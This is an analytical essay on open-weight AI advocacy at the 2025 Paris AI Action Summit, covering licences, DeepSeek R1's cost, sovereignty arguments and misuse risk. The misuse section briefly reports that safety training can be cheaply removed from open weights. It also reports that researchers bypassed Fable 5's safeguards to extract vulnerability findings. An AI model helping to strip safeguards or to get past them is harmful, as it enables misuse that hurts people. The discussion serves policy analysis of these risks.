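# Open-source and open-weight AI advocacy at the Paris AI Action Summit

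## What does "open" mean for an AI model, and why did it matter in Paris?

Open-source and open-weight AI advocacy is the effort to persuade governments and companies that anyone should be able to download, run and adapt AI models. It was unusually prominent at the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists two earlier summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024, and five themes for the Paris meeting: AI for public service (other summit papers call this "public interest AI"), the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

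The Paris summit was much bigger than its predecessors. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Bletchley Park was capped at 100 people. It also describes a shift in focus from safety to adoption and investment. Openness came up more often too. In *AI Action Summit* (2025), OpenUK, a British industry body that campaigns for open technology, repeats a story that speakers at Bletchley Park said "open source" only twice, and reports that speakers in Paris said it in every discussion. But OpenUK heard little or no debate there about what the phrase means for an AI model, a question on which specialists disagreed.

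### Weights, code and data

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them. During training, software adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. The weights then hold whatever the model has learned. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 671 billion weights, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

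With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send in their questions. The developer can monitor and filter those questions, raise the price or cut customers off. It loses that control once it publishes the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model offline, train it further on new examples (called fine-tuning), and keep using it even if the developer loses interest or goes bankrupt. But an open-weight release provides only the finished model. To rebuild it or check what went into it, users also need the training code and either the training data or a good account of it, which a fully open system includes.

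Licences complicate this, because a developer can release the weights and still attach conditions. Meta's Llama models are the best-known case. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Mark Zuckerberg presented it as open source, but Fortune (2023) pointed to a clause requiring any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a licence from Meta, and interpreted it as a way to lock out rivals. Later versions kept the clause, and the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) allows Meta to refuse such a licence at its own discretion. Users are counted in the month before the model's release, so the clause applies to a few very large companies but not to a start-up that passes the threshold later.

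All users must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Anyone who distributes a product containing the model must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who uses it to train and release another model must start that model's name with "Llama". If a user breaches the agreement, Meta can end it, and the user must then delete the files. Some versions of Llama have a further restriction for Europeans, including Llama 4, which came out after the summit. Llama 4's terms, reproduced in AboutCode's public database of licences, withhold the rights to its multimodal models (models that handle more than text) from individuals living in the European Union and companies based there. This restriction doesn't apply to end users of other firms' products that include the models.

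DeepSeek released R1 with far fewer restrictions, under the MIT License, a permissive software licence that allows commercial use. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem at length before it answers. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) called the model "fully open-source" and invited people to "distill & commercialize freely". *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) instead describes R1 as open weights and "not truly open source", because the training data is missing. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models component by component, lists the pretraining data as neither specified nor documented beyond a claim about its quantity. R1's users therefore have more legal freedom than Llama's, but they know no more about what the model was trained on.

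### Two definitions

The Open Source Initiative, a body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of a definition for AI in October 2024. It starts from four freedoms. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the Open Source Initiative requires the developer to supply three things:

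- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last item, data information, was the contentious one. It means a full description of the training data, including its origin and how the developer selected and labelled it, plus a list of where to find any data that is public or for sale. Developers do not have to release the data itself. Critics objected that without full access to the data, nobody can reproduce a system or properly check its security. In its explanation of *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative replied that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to the tiny niche of systems that can be trained on open data alone, while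 proprietary developers went on using everything else.

The Open Source Alliance, a group convened by Sam Johnston, presented a rival definition in Paris. It showed a draft at the Paris Open Source AI Summit, a preparatory event, according to its 22 January announcement, *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* (2025), and presented the definition again at the main summit on 11 February. The definition requires that anyone be able to download, use and distribute a model's weights without approval or a fee. Releasing the training data is optional, though the draft text of the *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* accepts that without the data, users may have only a limited ability to study and modify the model. *France 2030* (2025), a French government press release on 35 "AI Convergence" challenges run for the summit, listed the definition among the ten main results, which gave it official publicity but no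 legal force.

The alliance described its definition as a defence against "open washing", the practice of calling a model open source while holding back what others would need to reproduce it. The Open Source Alliance's release of 11 February, *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI "Open Washing"* (2025), treats training data as the equivalent of source code and says it must be accessible before a system can count as open source. The alliance was thus stricter than the Open Source Initiative about the term "open source", and it offered "open weight" as a lower standard for developers who fell short of it. A developer that described its data thoroughly but could not publish it might satisfy the Initiative and still be only "open weight" to the alliance.

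Llama 3.2 meets neither standard, because both rule out requiring users to ask permission. R1 meets the Open Weight Definition but not the Open Source Initiative's definition, because it lacks data information and training code. OpenUK lists Stanford, the House of Lords, Radboud University and a Mozilla project among those who prefer to rate the openness of code, weights and data separately, rather than judge a model simply open or not. This approach gives politicians no simple label, but it describes the actual releases better.

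### DeepSeek's three weeks

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit opened, and reported performance on a par with o1, then OpenAI's closed reasoning model. The next day President Trump presented Stargate, a costly programme to build very large AI data centres in the United States, yet DeepSeek seemed to have needed little computing power to build R1. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fell 17 per cent, a loss of about $600 billion, because investors feared that developers would buy fewer chips. The panic soon subsided. *A "DeepSeek Moment"?* (Pajot, 2025), a memo for the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, gives as one reason that cheaper models might spread so widely that total demand for chips would rise.

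Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts most publicly shared models, set out almost at once to fill in what DeepSeek had left out. It could do so because DeepSeek had published its method in some detail. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains it, the model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics, coding or logic problem, and a set of fixed rules scored every answer for a correct result and the right format. The software then compared each score with the rest of its group:

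advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Nobody had to write examples of good reasoning. R1-Zero, which learned only this way, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Its prose was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added readable examples and further rounds of training.

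DeepSeek's description of its method was not enough to reproduce R1. In a passage that OpenUK quotes, Hugging Face listed what remained unknown: how DeepSeek had assembled its reasoning data, which training settings worked best (no training code was available), and how computing power and data traded off against each other. A later version of DeepSeek's paper supplied many of the settings. OpenUK's report nonetheless gives the impression that Hugging Face had recreated the main innovations by the time of the summit, which it had not. Under Hugging Face's announcement, *Open-R1*, one of its authors told a reader that the post was an introduction, "not a claim that we've reproduced R1 yet", and the project page for *Open R1* describes a work in progress.

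### What the $5 million paid for

Much of the excitement about R1 came from its reported low training cost. OpenUK wrote that R1 had reportedly cut the cost of training a language model from $100 million to $5 million. Pajot also linked R1 to a figure of $6 million. In DeepSeek's own papers, the number is for V3, the general model from December 2024 whose base version DeepSeek then turned into R1. DeepSeek published the separate cost of training R1 only after the summit, in the later version of the R1 paper. Both of DeepSeek's calculations assume that renting an Nvidia H800 costs $2 an hour. The H800 is a weaker chip than the H100s that US export controls kept from China.

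| Training stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: preparation of examples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
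| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

The two totals add up to about $5.9 million, so the popular figure was roughly right for the whole chain of final training runs but wrong for R1 alone. It does not cover the full cost of producing such a model from scratch. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. R1's total counts only H800 time and leaves out the other chips DeepSeek used when it first tried the method on a smaller model. Both totals also omit salaries and the price of the machines. DeepSeek owns its data centres, so the $2 rent is notional.

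Pajot reports a specialist firm's claim that DeepSeek had 10,000 H100 chips, which would imply an investment of some $1.6 billion. He finds that figure more plausible than $6 million but treats the claim as unproven. The $6 million covers only the last successful training run, while the larger sum covers the infrastructure used to develop the model, which a government that wants its own DeepSeek would also have to pay for. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* repeats a cost ratio of one to fifty between DeepSeek and American rivals. Like most such comparisons, this is misleading unless the rival's figure also covers only the last successful run.

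The efficiency seems to have been real. V3 consists of many "expert" sub-networks and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, which saves a great deal of computation. OpenUK offered a different explanation, saying that DeepSeek built R1 by distilling existing open models, which means training a new model on an older one's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reverse, in which DeepSeek used R1's output to train six smaller models built on the open weights of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek concedes that some web pages in V3's training data contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, but denies adding such text on purpose.

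### How Paris read it

OpenUK found R1 less central to the summit's conversation than its timing might have suggested, and attributed this partly to a shortage of people in the room who could explain the technical nuances. CSIS's account of the two days doesn't mention DeepSeek. Neither source is a transcript, though, and OpenUK's shorter summary gives "the DeepSeek effect" its own heading. R1 probably mattered more for making openness look like a serious strategy before the summit than as a topic of discussion there. OpenUK notes that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had by then conceded that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

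R1 was both welcome and awkward for the French. Mistral, the Paris company that had made its name with open-weight models, could cite R1 as proof that a small laboratory could use such models to challenge the large American companies, but R1 came from a Chinese laboratory, DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V3 report names Mistral among the open-model developers catching up with their closed-model competitors, then claims that V3's base version is the strongest open base model available.

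Pajot, writing in March, called R1 an optimisation of existing technology and thought the comparison with Sputnik overblown. But he saw an opening for European firms, many of which build small, specialised models and would gain from lower costs. His reasons for caution were that R1 followed Beijing's line on Tiananmen, Taiwan and the Uyghurs, and that several countries had moved to ban DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to servers in China. Open weights help with the data problem, because a downloaded copy can run on a European machine without sending data elsewhere. They help less with the political slant, which stays in the weights until somebody trains it out. The European machine would also still need advanced chips. Pajot doubted whether the data-centre plans announced at the summit made financial or ecological sense, and feared that Europe would copy the American habit of building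 ever bigger instead of pooling its computing power and research.

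## Who argued for open models, and does the sovereignty argument hold?

On 5 February 2025, five days before the summit, its organiser Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy, told a parliamentary committee that France was betting on "open source and our talents" to respond to the American and Chinese lead. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), she wanted a "third way" of smaller open-source models for specific uses, which would need less computing power and energy. She saw DeepSeek as evidence that openness gave newcomers a cheaper and more agile route, one that the French developers Mistral and Kyutai had already chosen.

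Bouverot had also co-chaired the French government's AI commission. Pouget (2024) writes in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that, in its report, the commission largely dismissed the risks of the most advanced models as hype and suggested that talk of those risks helped justify barriers to entry that favoured big American companies. On that view, supporting open models is a form of competition policy. Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, made the link explicit by suggesting that open source could do what EU competition law might not. Pouget expected the French message to appeal to many countries if France could convince them it wasn't simply protecting its own would-be champions.

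Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave openness a smaller role. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (von der Leyen, 2025), she said that European AI "embraces the power of open source". She listed this third among the features of a European brand of AI, after industrial applications and cooperation, and said that open source could spread "along with proprietary systems". She devoted far more of the speech to computing power, including €10 billion for "AI factories" and a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment.

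### What the companies stood to gain

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was the best-known scientist arguing for open models. He said that secret research falls behind, that AI must not come from a handful of companies, and that countries should jointly train a common model. LeCun has defended open research for many years, but Meta also had a commercial interest in it, because developers who built on Llama improved and spread the company's technology at their own expense. OpenUK saw a more direct motive in Llama's licence, which it believed guaranteed Meta the option of a financial cut from any hugely successful product. This is an overstatement because products that grow later are exempt, but the licence did keep Meta's largest rivals from using Llama freely.

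Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, called DeepSeek "the Mistral of China". He was joking that his company had come first, at a time when some people in French technology thought DeepSeek had put it out of business. That week Mistral was also launching a new version of its assistant, Le Chat, which Loeve, reporting for Reuters, describes as a well-timed alternative to ChatGPT. She gives Mistral's reported value as €5.8 billion. Mensch told her that people were "realising that European players count". In March, he presented openness as the way to compete with DeepSeek, according to *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025).

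Mistral can give away weights and still make money from them by selling access to its models through its own cloud and sending engineers to work inside client companies. Free weights attract customers, and those worried about dependence on America have an extra reason to pay a French firm to help run the models.

Hugging Face had a simpler interest, because more open models mean more traffic on its site. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, signed an open letter on the eve of the summit. Fortune (2025) reports that the letter called for incentives to develop "smaller, open AI models that cater to people's needs", and for open-source AI to become more transparent, safe and accessible. It emphasized public data sets, which could help medical researchers and start-ups. This was a broader request than Mistral's or Meta's, since neither company's open-weight releases included the training data.

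Benoît Tabaka, Google's head of public policy in France, told Bouverot's parliamentary hearing that Google had kept Gemini, its most powerful model, closed to control its use, while a team in Paris had developed an open model called Gemma. He also warned deputies that an open model available from only one cloud company still locks its users in. The warning is sound, although Google sells cloud services and would gain if customers could switch to it more easily.

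### What Macron said

OpenUK credits Macron's "progressive policies", along with the French open-source community, for the attention openness received at the summit. There is some basis for this. Pouget traces Macron's promotion of openness in AI to at least 2018, and the French state paid for Lucie, a language model that OpenUK considers truly open. But Macron's statements in February 2025 were mostly about other things.

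Macron (2025) never mentions open source in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, the published text of his speech on 10 February, and nothing he promotes there depends on whether anyone can download Mistral's weights. He spoke of working "in an open world, whatever the geopolitics will be", by which he meant working with American, Chinese and Indian companies and investors. He announced €109 billion of private investment, French and foreign, much of it for data centres, and offered them France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". He also urged European companies to "buy European" and praised an agreement between Mistral and the carmakers Peugeot and Citroën.

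On 11 February Macron came closer to arguing for open models. Anadolu Agency's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025) quotes him as rejecting "any subjugation" and wanting "just and open access to these innovations for the entire planet". ANI's *French President backs PM Modi on fair access to AI* (2025) presents the call for access as an endorsement of remarks by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. But a cheap closed chatbot available in every country would also provide access, so the phrase is compatible with open models but is not a call for them.

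His interviews that week had a more competitive tone. He told CNN "We are not in the race today" and said he feared Europe would become merely a consumer of AI, according to Egypt Independent, which carried the interview. Piquard's *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés* reports that on French television he compared the €109 billion with Stargate, the American data-centre programme. *The 15 days that upended Macron's vision for European AI* (2025), a Politico article republished by Kritik Bakış, describes a change of purpose behind this tone. The organisers had first billed the summit as a push for more accessible technology, but after Stargate and DeepSeek it became a showcase for European companies. A French official summed up the president's message as "European preference".

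He kept to that line afterwards. In November 2025, France led a push to adopt European AI models in place of American and Chinese ones, according to Science|Business. Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026) recounts that Macron praised India Stack at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. India Stack is the public digital infrastructure that lets a Mumbai street vendor accept instant payments. It is a good example of a country building for itself, though it is not an AI model. So it is fair to say that Macron's government advocated open models in Paris, but there is little evidence that he did so himself at the summit.

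### The argument for independence

Advocates rarely set out the sovereignty argument in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. People and companies will do more and more of their work and reading through AI models.
2. If those models are closed and foreign, the developer or its government can cut off access, and the developer chooses the values built into them.
3. Nobody can recall weights that a user has already downloaded.
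4. A country that relies on open-weight models therefore stays independent.

Many people in Paris also worried about the values built into AI models. Bruno Bonnell, who runs the public investment programme France 2030, asked in the Politico article whether all chatbot answers should come "through the prism of Chinese or American cultures". Open weights offer a partial remedy, because a French university can train a downloaded model further on French texts. But the university starts with whatever the original developer put in, including any political slant like R1's. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking in a personal capacity, warned the deputies that states could use the open-source ecosystem for political or strategic ends.

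Safety advocates agree that downloaded weights are permanent. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that wants specialised rules for open-weight AI, warns that developers cannot recall the weights and that users can easily strip out the safeguards. But permanence does not keep a model useful. At the parliamentary hearing, the left-wing deputy Sophia Chikirou asked what had become of Bloom, an open model that about a thousand researchers had helped to build with support from France's national research centre. One French professor had said in 2023 that Bloom gave the country no reason to envy ChatGPT. Bouverot answered that Bloom was still available on Hugging Face. France did still have the model, but this answer did little to address Chikirou's real complaint that France had lost ground.

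The conclusion has a larger gap, because a country needs more than weights. It also needs advanced chips to run them, and the American government had tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the summit. Macron's plan for chips relied on partnerships with American and Asian manufacturers, and the data centres he celebrated relied on foreign money, including more than €30 billion from the United Arab Emirates. Tabaka pointed out that Mistral's models could run in French data centres, but at the time Google and Microsoft were distributing the models, and the French cloud company Scaleway was only about to start.

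An American executive order had already required US cloud companies to report when foreigners trained powerful models on their machines. Pouget writes that the French AI commission saw this as an attempt to slow down foreign developers and spy on them. Open weights would not have helped, since the order concerned the machines used for training. A company that runs an open model on a rented American server still depends on a foreign cloud provider, even if it no longer depends on a foreign model developer.

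Buying European and using open models address different parts of the sovereignty problem. A French bank could follow Macron's advice to buy European by paying for a closed French model. That would keep the money and expertise in Europe and put the supplier under European law, but the bank could still lose access if the supplier failed. If the bank instead downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, which would satisfy the open-source advocates, it would control its own copy but have no say over the next version. Only an open-weight European model run on European machines meets both demands, and it has to be good enough for the bank to want it. Michael Jackson, an American investor in Paris, told Politico that companies such as Mercedes or LVMH "need the best provider", not one chosen because it is local.

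Some also suspected that sovereignty was a pretext for helping Mistral. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at Ifri, said that France had "wanted to protect this French nugget" during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. That shows the government had a commercial interest in the argument. But dependence on foreign technology was still real, and a country without a company like Mistral would have had the same reason to worry about it.

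A more modest idea of sovereignty avoids some of these objections. CEPA, a think tank, describes Macron's third way as an alliance of European and non-European countries, with India as a leading member, and contrasts this with the usual aim of keeping models, infrastructure and data in domestic hands. Independence would mean having several partners, so that no single one could shut a country out. Open weights suit that aim well but are much less useful to a government that wants to control every part of the system.

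### Eighteen days in June 2026

In 2025 the threat of a foreign government cutting off a closed model was mostly hypothetical. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model: Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

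Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved a set of American organisations for Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The order was in force for 18 days, though some press reports said two weeks and others three.

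The reason was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall. When it repeated the test, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of an order against its own product. For foreign customers, though, the order's merits mattered less than its speed. They got no notice and had no say, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

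LeCun, who had left Meta by then, was in Paris that week for the VivaTech trade fair. He compared the order to a ban on the printing press, and TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." Maddyness reports that he told the same audience all the governments he had spoken to wanted sovereignty in AI and were right to want it.

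The episode clearly confirms the second step of the argument. A European company that ran Mistral's or DeepSeek's weights on its own machines lost nothing during those 18 days. Switching to another American supplier would have protected it less, because the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

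But the practical loss was limited, because foreign users had had Fable 5 for three days and could fall back on Anthropic's earlier models. Open weights let the European company with its own copy of Mistral keep using it, but the company did without the strongest model before, during and after the order. That trade-off makes more sense when the open model is not far behind and an interruption would do serious harm. A hospital or a power company might well accept a weaker model for the sake of continuity, but a software firm might not.

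Publishing Fable 5's weights would not have made the dispute go better either. The government could not then have withdrawn the model after three days. Advocates of open models want exactly that protection, but a government that knows it cannot withdraw a model later has more reason to block its release. Anthropic has since promised American officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they can run their own tests before a broad release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement "a fragile truce". Foreign customers have their access back but know that the American government can take it away.

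### Who will release the next model?

At the 2025 hearing, the Socialist deputy Pierre Pribetich asked how anyone could guarantee that open-source AI would stay open under financial pressure. Tabaka answered with his useful point about cloud lock-in, but he did not say what would happen if a developer stopped publishing.

Meta was the most prominent American supporter of open weights in Paris. Its representative Laurent Solly was still stressing the company's commitment at VivaTech in June 2025, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source and the future of European AI sovereignty*. Meta has since retreated from open releases. LeCun left at the end of 2025, complaining that the company focused too much on short-term gains and catching up with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who had downloaded Llama kept their copies, but anyone counting on Meta for better free models had to look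 elsewhere.

They mostly looked to China. The Centre for Future Generations says DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen dominate open-weight AI, while the leading American systems are closed and Mistral doesn't compete at the frontier. LeCun made the same contrast at VivaTech in 2026, and Mensch has used it to tease the Americans. After Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis put China's lag at about six months, Mensch dismissed the idea that China was behind as a "fairy tale" at Davos in January 2026, according to TahawulTech's *Mistral head suggests that China is not behind the West in AI*. Mensch obviously benefits when open models are well regarded, but few people now dispute that the Chinese ones are strong.

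Chinese companies can change their minds about openness too. In November 2026 Alibaba launched a new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, without releasing its weights. One closed flagship doesn't mean that Chinese developers are abandoning open models, but a country relying on Qwen for its independence had no more influence over Alibaba's decision than Llama's users had over Meta's.

LeCun's old proposal for a jointly trained model is aimed at this weakness. If several countries trained the model together, no single company could withhold the next one. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI and has LeCun as its chief science adviser, now sponsors the proposal under the name Project Tapestry. The partners would build frontier open models without gathering all their data and computing power in one place. At VivaTech, LeCun described the goal as a free foundation model on which anyone could build an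 assistant suited to their own language, culture and values.

They would still have to agree on what to train, pay for it, and keep up with companies that spend far more. Jean-Baptiste Kempf, a French open-source developer, argued at VivaTech in 2025 that Europe had managed similar projects before, since Linux and Python began as collaborative projects with European founders. Those examples give more reason for optimism about cooperation than about funding, because volunteers could write much of that software on ordinary computers.

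LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, which raised €1 billion in 2026, works on "world models" that learn from video, sound and other sensors to predict the results of actions. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he calls large language models "completely useless, essentially" for that kind of data. He sees world models as the race that Europe can still win. Governments that take his advice on sovereignty would be paying for a shared foundation model while he, its leading advocate, puts his company's money into a successor.

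## Do open models make misuse easier, and what did advocates reply?

If governments paid for a shared foundation model and published its weights, fraudsters and hostile states could download it as easily as hospitals and start-ups. This is the main safety objection to open models. Both this objection and the case for independence rest on the fact that nobody can take back a published model.

Suppose a developer discovers, a month after release, that its model is very good at breaking into hospital computers. If the model is closed, the developer can search its records for customers who have used it that way, close their accounts, add a filter or switch the model off. If the weights are public, the model runs on other people's machines, so the developer has no records to search. It can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one. The model's built-in refusals won't stop them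 for long either, because anyone with the weights can change how the model behaves.

Removing safeguards is also cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing power. Other researchers have removed the protections of a closed model, so keeping the weights private does not guarantee that safeguards will hold. But removing them from a closed model is harder, and the developer can still cut off access afterwards.

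### The 2025 safety report and marginal risk

Delegates in Paris could read both sides of this argument in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had produced with 96 other experts. *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (Van de Blankevoort, 2025) quotes Bengio telling a meeting during the summit that the report "doesn't make any recommendations". The report's chapter on open-weight models does not call for a ban.

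The experts estimated that the computing power to train Google's Gemini cost $191 million, far more than most universities could pay. Open weights let people without that much money start from a finished model. Speakers of a minority language can train it further on their own texts, and many more researchers can look for faults. But open weights also help people who want a model for harmful purposes and could never have built one. A released model's faults also spread to the products companies build with it, and those companies may never install the corrected version. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which puts off casual users, but people can still keep and share copies, since even the largest Llama 3.1 model fits on a USB stick.

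The experts reported broad agreement that governments should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what people could already do. They cited early studies of chatbots from 2023, in which people with only an internet connection found information about biological weapons about as often as people who also had a chatbot, so the chatbots added little danger. But they also cited several studies that found the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion had significantly increased the production of sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

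Advocates of open models could also point to the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, which concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency still wanted the government to be able to monitor the risks and act if they grew.

However, a low marginal risk can be misleading. If each of ten releases made serious attacks 5 per cent more common than before, each might look tolerable, but together they would make attacks 63 per cent more common. The experts call this the "boiling frog" scenario and say that to avoid it, companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk they will accept.

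The result also depends heavily on the comparison. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open-weight model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran two hacking tests on it and reported the scores in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In one test, models try to build attacks on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, and in the other they try to solve security puzzles. CAISI ran the closed models with their outer filters switched off.

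| Model | Weights | Building attacks | Security puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | Not available | 32% (estimate) |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 adds nothing for an attacker who can get past the filters on GPT-5.5, which is better at both tasks. For other attackers, the relevant comparison is with the open models already available, and GLM-5.2 solved about seven percentage points more of the puzzles than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Break-ins would not necessarily rise by the same amount, because an attack also takes a target, money and patience. Within weeks Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That raised the baseline,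 so GLM-5.2 added less to the risk from then on, although the total risk had risen.

### Fu Ying and Bengio

At a side event in Paris organised by the Tony Blair Institute, Bengio debated open models with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu argued that open source gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems" and that the secrecy of the large companies makes people nervous. Bengio replied that open source also leaves the technology open to criminals, but he conceded that "from a safety point of view" it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

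Bengio and Fu agreed more than the BBC's headline suggests. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) confirms Bengio's concession and herself concedes that open source "carries risks". She notes that Chinese companies mostly favour open source, so her safety argument also suited China's industry.

The panel most likely took place on Monday 10 February. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the university where Fu works, gives that date, and Zhao's *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* also places the panel on Monday. The BBC describes it as "ahead of" a summit starting on Monday, which suggests 9 February, but doesn't give the panel's date.

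Fu and Bengio could both be right, because she was mainly talking about unintended faults and he was talking about people who mean to do harm. Her claim is also stronger for finding faults than for fixing them. OpenAI can fix a known fault in ChatGPT for every user at once, while DeepSeek can only release a new version and hope that people install it.

### What the advocates offered

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Columbia University had been developing arguments like Fu's since 2023, when they coordinated an open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. More than 1,800 people signed it. In November 2024 they gathered over 45 specialists in San Francisco, partly to prepare a research agenda for the Paris summit. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) sets out the results. Its co-authors include employees of Meta, Mistral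 and Hugging Face, which all had an interest in open models, but also a researcher from the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the industry.

Advocates rely heavily on outside scrutiny. Independent researchers can examine the inside of an open model, for instance with Gemma Scope, a set of tools Google published for studying its Gemma models. Closed services often withhold even the probabilities behind their answers, which are needed for some standard measures of performance. Outside scrutiny partly answers the misuse argument, because researchers may find a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard that the developer missed. But finding such a problem does not stop anyone from exploiting it, and the 2025 safety report adds that faults in an open model can reveal similar ones in closed models.

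François and colleagues also called for shared safety tools, such as filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Closed models usually come with some of these, but a start-up that downloads open weights has to assemble its own from products that often duplicate one another or don't work together. Better free tools would make the start-up's chatbot safer and harder for customers to abuse, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from running the model at home without the filters.

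François and colleagues say in the proceedings that they concentrated on accidental harm and on deliberate misuse by people with little skill, and left sophisticated attacks for separate work. They argue that people debating openness focus too much on malicious users and neglect careless ones. One of their examples is transcription software that invented medical treatments in patients' records. Their point about priorities is fair, but it doesn't address Bengio's worry about criminals.

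A more direct reply comes from computer security, where specialists have long disputed whether to publish tools that can both test and attack computer systems. François and colleagues quote CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which describes a general consensus among security specialists that publication helps defenders more than attackers, many of whom would get the tools anyway. If the same is true of AI models, the risk of misuse is not a good reason to keep them closed. It may well be true of hacking, because a defender can use an open model to find and repair a flaw, but it is much less plausible for sexual deepfakes, where the victim has no flaw to repair.

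LeCun stressed a different reply, the danger of concentrated control. Someone could accept every step of the misuse argument and still think it worse for a few companies to decide what everyone's AI will say. Testing models can't settle how to weigh that concern against safety from misuse, or establish that open weights spread power. The 2025 safety report expects open weights to help small firms that build applications, but finds the effect on model developers uncertain. A company whose free model becomes the standard gains from other people's improvements, as Meta did with Llama, and can recruit the engineers who made them.

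### How well the safeguards held

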